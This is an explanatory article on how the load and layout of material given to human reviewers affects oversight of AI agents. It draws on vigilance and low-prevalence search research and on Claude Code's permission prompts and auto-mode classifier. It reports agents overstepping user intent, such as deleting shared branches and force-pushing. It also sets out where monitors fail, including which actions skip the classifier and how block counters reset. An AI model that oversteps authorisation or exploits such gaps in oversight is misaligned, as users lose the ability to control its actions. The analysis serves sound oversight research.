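# How the amount and arrangement of material shown to human reviewers affects oversight of AI

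## What reviewers of AI work do and how their reliability is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does and correct, stop or reverse it where necessary. Regulators rely on it heavily, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight has become harder as AI has moved from giving single answers to working as agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who has a job to finish while judging steps that arrive faster than anyone can properly read them.

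How well people review AI work depends partly on their skill and care. It also depends on choices someone made before they started: how many items they get, how large each one is, how the evidence is laid out, and whether a mistake can still be undone. Organisations that find their checks failing often add another check instead of changing those choices.

### One agent, three scopes

A reviewer, here, is the person who decides whether to accept, reject or correct a piece of work or a proposed action. With Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reviewers can check the same work at quite different points. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a Manual mode, in which the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Another setting lets the agent edit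 files in its working folder freely, and the user reads the changes afterwards as a list of lines added and removed. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, routine approvals are handled by a classifier, an automatic system that sorts actions into those that may proceed and those that may not. The user may then see little until the work is done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that research agents at the self-driving company Nuro run overnight and return finished pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the main code) by morning.

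These arrangements differ in scope, the amount of work a reviewer is shown for one decision. If an agent runs 40 commands, edits six files and submits one pull request during a repair job, a reviewer could make 40 small decisions by checking every command, six by checking each file's changes, or one large decision by checking the finished task. Scope therefore affects load, the number of items a reviewer must decide on in a given time. A wider scope means fewer decisions but more material in each, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of reading.

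It also moves the decision later, because all 40 commands have run by the time the pull request arrives. That matters little for a reversible action, meaning one that can be fully undone with acceptable effort and expense after someone finds the error. On a severity scale that Anthropic applied to real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Reviewing the finished task cannot undo a leak. Actions that look alike can also differ in whether they are reversible. According to Anthropic's documentation on restoring earlier versions, users can use the rewind function to undo edits the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not file changes made through shell commands.

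Users can also ask for a plan and approve it before the agent edits anything. This lets them review the whole task in one decision, but they see only what the agent intends to do. A later command may still be a mistake even if the plan is sound.

Reviewers often have to judge actions that are not obviously dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one incident that began with a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command alone does not show which the user meant, and a reviewer who sees it without the original request has little basis for judging it.

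Escalation means passing an item from an automatic check to a person, or from one person to a more thorough review. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user when its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A review layer is an additional complete check of the same material, as when a second engineer reads a pull request that a colleague has already approved. A layer adds less when the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

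### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error or danger, here 1%. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The figures below are invented to show how a fairly good reviewer might perform.

| | 10 dangerous actions | 990 acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 8 hits | 22 false alarms | 30 |
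| Reviewer approves | 2 misses | 968 correct acceptances | 970 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer accepts, here 2 in 10, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer rejects, here 22 in 990, or about 2.2%. Despite this low rate, false alarms outnumber correctly rejected dangerous items 22 to 8, because far more of the items are acceptable than dangerous. The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide to reliability, since this reviewer gets 97.6% right and someone who approved everything without reading would get 99%.

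The prevalence of dangerous items depends on whether reviewers judge single commands or whole tasks. If 1,000 commands are divided into 25 tasks of 40 commands each, and ten dangerous commands fall in ten different tasks, then 1% of commands are dangerous but 40% of tasks contain a dangerous command.

Companies can easily count approvals, but an approval rate doesn't measure a reviewer's reliability. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone can't establish it. The reviewer in the table also approved 97% of actions. A reviewer who caught one dangerous action and raised 29 false alarms would have had the same approval rate while missing 90% of the dangerous actions. A flawless reviewer would have approved 99%.

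The algebra shows why. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *M* and false alarm rate *F*, the approval rate is

*pM* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

The approval rate depends on the prevalence of bad commands, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and all three are unknown. At a prevalence of 1%, raising the miss rate from zero to 100% raises the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a slight change in false alarms would hide that increase. This also makes it hard to interpret the 93% approval rate Anthropic gave in its earlier article. Since then, users may have become more careless, or the agent may have started proposing fewer bad commands.

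To measure a miss rate, researchers have to know which items were bad. They can plant known errors among the ordinary items or collect real errors after the fact. Anthropic took the second approach when it tested its classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The weakness of this approach is that it leaves out errors nobody noticed.

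### Sensitivity and criterion

Miss rates and false alarm rates have to be read together, because any reviewer can lower one by letting the other rise. A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, provides separate measures of how well a reviewer tells good work from bad and how readily they reject work.

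The theory supposes that each action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Dangerous actions arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, since a harmless deletion can look alarming and a harmful one routine. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, divided by the spread of each range. It measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer says "bad". If both ranges follow normal curves of equal spread, then

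*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For the reviewer in the table, with 80% hits and 2.2% false alarms, this gives 0.84 + 2.01, or about 2.85. The reviewer with one hit and 29 false alarms comes out at about 0.6. Their approval rates are identical.

The better reviewer could become more reluctant to say "bad", which researchers call a conservative shift, without losing any ability to tell good actions from bad. If the reviewer's criterion rises until only half of the dangerous actions exceed it, false alarms drop from 22 to about two, and misses rise from two to five. Someone looking only at the misses would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had got worse at the job.

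Anthropic's classifier illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It has two stages: a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% on ordinary traffic and a miss rate of 6.6% on 52 dangerous actions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Part of this change is a shift in criterion, but the second stage also seems to have improved discrimination. Under the equal-spread formula, raising the filter's threshold for flagging until false alarms fell to 0.4% would have raised misses to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the miss rates are based on only 52 actions.

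### Why a reviewer misses an error

A reviewer's miss looks the same in the records whatever caused it, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

The decline of attention over time has the longest research history. During the Second World War, airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for the faint marks of German submarines. *Workload Transition* recounts that these men, though trained and motivated, missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift. He had people watch a six-inch pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Detection fell reliably after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, compares three early laboratory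 studies of this kind. Observers caught about 67% to 85% of signals at first, and just over 50% to 75% by the end of the watch.

Psychologists have argued ever since about what declines. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that observers became more reluctant to report a signal. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies largely supported the second view, but critics replied in 2016 that many modern tests produce almost no false alarms. When false alarms are already that rare, greater reluctance to report a signal can only reduce hits, and the formula wrongly counts this as lost sensitivity. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found evidence for both changes, and also for lapses, in which the observer fails to respond at all. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some reported losses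 of sensitivity are artefacts, but not that all are.

The remedies for this decline are better established than its cause. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect. The half-hour figure probably does not apply to AI review, because a radar observer waits for something to happen, whereas a person approving commands has to respond to every one.

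After many similar requests, people tend to approve with less attention, a habit that Mitchell and colleagues and others call approval fatigue. It should depend more on the number and similarity of the requests than on the hours worked, so removing routine requests may reduce it more than rest would. Anthropic's figures offer weak support for this. Users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans, so the same people evidently can reject things when the question looks different. But the comparison is imperfect, because users also reject plans to ask for changes, and plans may be wrong more often.

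Rarity affects detection by raising reviewers' criterion, the strength of evidence they need before they call an item dangerous. People who seldom see a dangerous item come to expect none. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, hits and false alarms both became less frequent as targets became rarer. The criterion can also rise within a single session. The psychologist A. Craig argued from 30 published studies that observers start by overestimating how common targets are, then report fewer to match the frequency they encounter, which would account for much of the apparent decline in attention.

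Such an adjustment is partly rational. To keep total costs down, a reviewer should reject an action only if the evidence favours danger by odds of more than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If 1% of actions are dangerous and a miss is as bad as a needless rejection, the evidence must favour danger by 99 to 1 before a reviewer should reject an action. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the required ratio falls to about 1 to 10, and the reviewer should reject even some actions that look probably safe. Even fully rested reviewers can make the mistake of setting their criterion by how rare danger is and ignoring how much worse a miss is. Correcting this requires changing what reviewers expect, what they stand to lose, or the mix of items that reaches them.

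Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It can occur on the first item of the day and with common errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the related failure to monitor an automatic system properly. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Users of AI agents often create this condition by turning to other work while the agent runs.

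The bias can take specific forms with coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This suggests showing reviewers the evidence before the machine's verdict, and giving them time free of other work to examine it. A second reviewer who starts from the same confident summary is liable to be misled in the same way.

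## Baggage and mammogram searches: why rare errors are missed

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly through visual search, in which people look for one kind of object among others. Airport screeners and radiologists do this for a living, and their targets are nearly always absent. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect.

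### An artificial baggage search

Participants in the 2005 experiment searched computer displays that loosely resembled X-ray images at an airport checkpoint. They could look for as long as they liked before answering whether a target was there, and they then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each display stayed visible until the participant answered, whereas Mackworth's observers could miss a signal because it had gone before they noticed it.

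Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults. Participants looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, in an array of 3 to 18 grey, partly blurred pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Tools appeared in 50% of displays in one block of trials, 10% in another and 2% in the longest. The researchers compared the task to airport security and warned participants not to answer "absent" automatically. Among the ten participants who worked under the usual rules, the miss rate still rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as tools became rarer.

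Their false alarms also fell, from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%. These averages give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3.7 in all three blocks. By that measure, the participants remained equally good at telling tools from other things and only became less willing to report one. The calculation is rough because it rests on between four and seven false alarms in each block.

The formula can't show where the reluctance arises. A participant may have judged that there was no tool, or may have seen it just after pressing the wrong key. To separate these possibilities, Fleck and Mitroff gave the other ten participants a key that reversed their previous answer. This group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after. The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes slips of action, in which people notice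 the target but answer too fast.

That conclusion was probably too strong. With ten people, a rise from 4% to 10% could easily be real but not statistically significant, and in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that searchers often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Still, the correction key let searchers fix many misses with almost no downside. The equivalent for someone approving an agent's commands would be a few seconds to take back an approval before the command runs. This would help only with mistakes the person notices immediately.

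### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would occur among radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a working hospital. Evans and colleagues took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancers that a biopsy confirmed then or later and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. Over nine months they slipped these, under invented names, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they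 were in a study.

In routine work the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of these cancers were visible to a trained person who expected to see some.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The sensitivity formula gives a less clear-cut result here than it did for the tools, with a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the false alarm rate in the clinic should have been about 10%. Interruptions or time pressure may have made the clinical readings worse, or the difference in *d′* may be noise, since each planted case was read only once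 in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. False alarms in the laboratory did not send anyone for further tests, which by itself makes it easier to say "cancer". Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients appeared real, and that the ideal experiment is impossible because they would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

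Some studies have found no effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. But the overall evidence for the effect is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one with targets in about half of the displays. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, shifting their criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was indistinguishable from zero. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

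The estimate of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. But reducing an effect of that size to zero would take a great many unpublished studies that found no effect.

### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

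A searcher has to decide whether each item is a target and whether to keep looking. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity affects both decisions: people raise their criterion for calling an item a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people stop early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), searchers look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) reports that radiologists never looked directly at the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they missed.

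Haste alone doesn't explain the effect, though. Wolfe and Van Wert also ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags held a target. False alarms went up, but the very frequent "present" answers did not get faster, according to their abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Expectations had shifted the searchers' criterion for answering "present" without making them rush.

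The two changes compound, because a searcher finds a target only by both looking at it and recognising it:

miss rate = 1 − (share of targets looked at × share of those recognised).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a searcher looks at 90% of targets and recognises 95% of those, so they miss 14.5% of all targets. If rarity lowers the two figures to 80% and 87%, they miss about 30%, so two fairly small drops together roughly double the misses.

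In North America, three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). Among 10,000 women, that is about 35 cancers. Radiologists with the 12% miss rate that Evans and colleagues found in the laboratory would overlook about four of them, and radiologists with the 30% rate found in the clinic would overlook ten or eleven. Taking the false alarm rates at face value, the clinical readers would also recall about 700 fewer healthy women, or roughly 110 fewer for each additional missed cancer. The test set deliberately included hard cases, so real clinics will have different rates. On these figures, though, anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 110 needless recalls should prefer the criterion radiologists used in the laboratory.

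The rarity of each kind of target also has its own effect on how often people miss it. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity may account for part of this, since players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, but a reviewer would miss more of the rarest targets whatever the cause.

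### Remedies that failed and remedies that helped

Most attempts to reduce the effect have done little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that, in seven experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, forcing people to answer more slowly or mixing in common targets did not help them find more rare ones. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) showed searchers which parts of an image they had already looked at. Only one of their six experiments found a benefit, and it disappeared in a nearly identical repeat. Results for having two people search are mixed, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases worked no better than double reading.

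*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tried another approach, in which people had to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people now flagged an item in every display, including those with no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

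Motivation somewhat affects how often people miss rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), larger rewards for rare targets reduced the prevalence effect, although prevalence still mattered more than reward. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had untrained volunteers search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. That group missed far fewer cancers than a group with no feedback (a difference of 1.63 standard deviations) but raised more false alarms (a difference of 1.29), and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change significantly. False warnings about both kinds of error did not reduce misses and still increased false alarms. In further experiments,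 signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not in mammograms, while stressing the medical importance of the task helped with mammograms.

Only one of the seven 2007 experiments succeeded. Partway through a long run in which few bags contained a weapon, participants searched a short burst in which half of them did, and after each answer they saw where the weapon was. They then found more of the rare weapons in the ordinary bags. They also raised more false alarms, which is what we would expect if the burst had mainly lowered their criterion.

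Becker and colleagues instead scattered the known targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. About half of the students also got 50 probe displays, each with a planted T whose position the program revealed after they answered. The rest got a burst of 50 displays, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, without a measurable increase in false alarms.

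In a later experiment in the same paper, with 81 students and two possible targets, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes. For the letter in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another version, all the probes contained the same letter, and students got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested this was because the probes drew people's eyes towards shapes resembling the planted letter, rather than making them inspect more of the display. The probes also worked without feedback, although feedback improved accuracy overall.

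Becker and colleagues interpret the steady false alarm rate as a sign that probes improve sensitivity and do not just loosen the criterion, but this is uncertain. False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout, too few for the researchers to calculate *d′*, so a looser criterion might not have raised them noticeably. Probes could well cause more false alarms on harder material, where more harmless things look dangerous.

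Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that projects fictitious weapons into images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rose at airports that adopted it. However, authorities keep the performance data secret, and the system is mainly used for training and monitoring.

Feedback accompanied the bursts and probes that helped, yet Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the low-prevalence effect by about 0.97 standard deviations, with a wide interval (0.08 to 1.86). The effect of feedback probably depends on what people learn to expect from it. When targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas during a burst of common targets people learn from it that there is often something there. Feedback summaries at the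 end of each block made no difference to the criterion, but those data came from a single publication.

### When an AI system makes fewer mistakes

As an AI agent improves, its reviewers will have fewer errors to find, and these experiments suggest that they will also catch a smaller share of them. The table applies the miss rates from Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, without the correction key, to 10,000 hypothetical agent actions. People reviewing an agent's commands probably won't have exactly these miss rates.

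| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions | Reviewer catches | Reviewer accepts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 81% |
| 2% | 200 | 138 | 62 | 69% |

The improvement is still worthwhile. When bad actions fall from 10% to 2%, the number that get past the reviewer drops from 190 to 62. That is about a threefold drop, compared with a fivefold drop in the agent's own errors. The total would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than prevalence shrank. Here, even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only 200 bad actions, slightly more than the original 190.

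The total number of missed errors can easily rise if people respond to a better agent by giving it more to do. At five times the volume, 50,000 actions with 2% bad contain 1,000 errors again, and the reviewer now accepts 310 of them instead of 190, assuming the extra load doesn't make the reviewer any worse. Users can also cancel the gain by letting an agent they have come to trust touch production systems, where errors can do more harm. A falling number of incidents is weak evidence that reviewers are still performing well, because a better agent produces the same fall.

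The mix of errors is also likely to change, because developers can most easily train away the mistakes they see often. The errors that remain will tend to be kinds that reviewers have rarely seen, and the Airport Scanner figures suggest that people will be especially poor at finding them.

Planting errors could help reviewers catch real ones, but it would take many planted errors. In the first probe experiment, planted displays raised the share of displays containing targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a stream of 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, someone would have to plant 320 more dangerous actions. That would add nearly a third to the reviewer's load, and the program would have to block any planted command the reviewer approved. The planted errors would also need to resemble the real dangers, since practice at catching reckless deletions might not help reviewers catch leaked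 passwords. Estimating a miss rate over time would take far fewer planted errors, and in most workplaces that is a better reason to plant them. Evans and colleagues suggest the same use for planted mammograms.

Users may learn to assume that commands are safe when the ones they approve run and nothing visibly goes wrong. This experience resembles the trial-by-trial feedback that enlarged the criterion shift, but it is less accurate because a harmful command can also finish without any sign of trouble.

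### How far luggage resembles code

The case for applying these results to AI review is strongest for the criterion, because people become reluctant to report rare things even in tasks that involve little searching. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces or picked out cancerous blood cells. In both tasks, rarity made people more conservative when they received feedback. Reviewing proposed commands is also a long series of yes-or-no judgments in which one answer is nearly always right. Early stopping seems likely to apply too, because a reviewer of a long code change also has to decide when to stop reading.

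The eye-movement findings apply less well to AI oversight. Screeners can recognize a gun by its shape, but a harmful line of code may look like any other line. Directing a reviewer to suspicious text would not have helped in Anthropic's branch-deletion incident, because seeing the problem required knowing what the user had meant. Code reviewers can also run the code, question the agent or look up the original request, none of which the participants in these experiments could do.

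Prevalence also differs between the two kinds of work. Ordinary bugs may be common enough in code changes that reviewers expect to find some. If so, the effect should be weak for bugs and strong for rarer problems such as sabotage or a destructive command. The laboratory volunteers also knew what they were searching for and, unlike most users of agents, had nothing else to do. The 1,053 testers who encountered one dangerous command among their permission prompts were in a situation much closer to ordinary work.

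## Permission prompts in Claude Code: 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

People who answer permission prompts in Claude Code are usually trying to get a program working, and each prompt interrupts them. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), shows the command (`npm test`), and asks whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for similar commands, say yes and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Refusing without a comment stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

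When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. Users can also write rules to allow an action, block it or always ask about it. Block rules override ask rules, and both override allow rules.

Many people have used these options to get rid of prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had a hand-written allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Without an automatic check, then, many users would realistically have had no check.

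### One swapped prompt

Anthropic wanted to know whether its classifier was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to prompts. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

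Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked it in 800 cases where the tester had approved it, while the tester blocked it in only six where auto mode allowed it. Both blocked it in 137 cases, and both allowed it in the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
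| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rates are therefore 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, fewer than the 16 or so they would have caught at their average rate. Some commands were evidently hard for both, and having both check would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

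The testers' miss rate was almost three times the 31% that Fleck and Mitroff found for their rarest tools, so rarity can't account for a rate this high. But unlike Fleck and Mitroff's participants, the testers had code to write, and nobody had told them to watch for danger.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

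This is probably approval fatigue, at least partly. But even the testers who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might recover the twelve percentage points lost as the session went on, but most of the misses would remain, unless the testers were already in the habit of clicking "yes" before they started.

The decline is also a comparison between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how the organisers chose when to make the swap, or whether they randomised the timing. If the timing depended on the tester's own progress, those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap. The group that saw the command late would then include more careless people, and the blocking rate would fall even if nobody got tired.

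That explanation could account for the whole decline only if the early and late groups differed greatly. Suppose each tester is either careful or careless and stays that way throughout the session. For the rate to fall from 17% to 5%, careful testers would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in the early group as in the late one. A smaller difference could still have exaggerated the decline. Randomly assigning the dangerous command to, say, the fifth or the sixtieth prompt would settle the question, provided the organisers also counted testers who stopped before reaching it.

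### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users. The code wasn't theirs, and they might reasonably have assumed that a vendor's test environment contained nothing worth protecting. For ordinary users, 13.6% could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and real users may have approved thousands of harmless commands before a bad one turns up. The study gives no way of telling which influence was stronger.

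It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog. Testers who couldn't read shell commands wouldn't have recognised a dangerous one, however closely they looked.

Anthropic also does not say how many different commands there were. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% might depend heavily on one or two that it misclassified, and the 1,053 trials would be much weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem.

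The largest gap in the data is the testers' false alarm rate, meaning how often they refused ordinary prompts. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught the dangerous command about as often as these testers did. If they refused ordinary prompts as often as real users do, 3% of the time, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8. The classifier's sensitivity is about 3.9, based on its 89% detection rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured earlier on its own employees' traffic. Both estimates are rough because they mix data from different settings, but only very large errors could account for a difference of that size.

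Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and the same article reported that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. It described the method in only a couple of paragraphs. Still, the main finding could hold even if the study were quite biased. If ordinary users caught these commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54% of them. The study can't show that the classifier beats someone who reads every command carefully, because hardly any of the testers seem to have done so.

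### Who decides in auto mode

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. The user's own rules come first and usually decide the outcome. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Auto mode next approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working folder, except edits to some protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

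The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic's engineers withheld the agent's explanations and the output of its commands because they worried that the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they added the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It missed the fewest cases when it saw only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

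When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore tends to add one attempt without interrupting the user. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

Auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and manual prompts return until the user approves the action in question. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the total continues through the session. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run, the action doesn't go ahead and the agent moves on to other work.

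Random false alarms would almost never trigger this escalation. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row is about one in 16 million, and reaching 20 would take around 5,000 actions on average. So the cause is nearly always that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging something harmless. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is usually the classifier's misjudgment, typically because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If that's right, most requests that reach the user this way are safe, and users may learn to approve them by reflex as well.

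The rule also responds only to what the classifier blocks. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action runs and the count of consecutive blocks resets to zero. A person sees a dangerous action before it runs only if the classifier has blocked several actions, or if the user has written a rule that always requires a prompt for that kind of command.

### Misreading what the user wanted

Anthropic's engineers examined misses behind the 17% miss rate in their earlier test on real cases. In most of these, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as consent to a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The engineers had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

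According to the current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent may overwrite, and it normally covers only one action. Restrictions are easier to impose. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. The ban can be lost, though, if the program condenses a long conversation and drops the message.

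Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of problem. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

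Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

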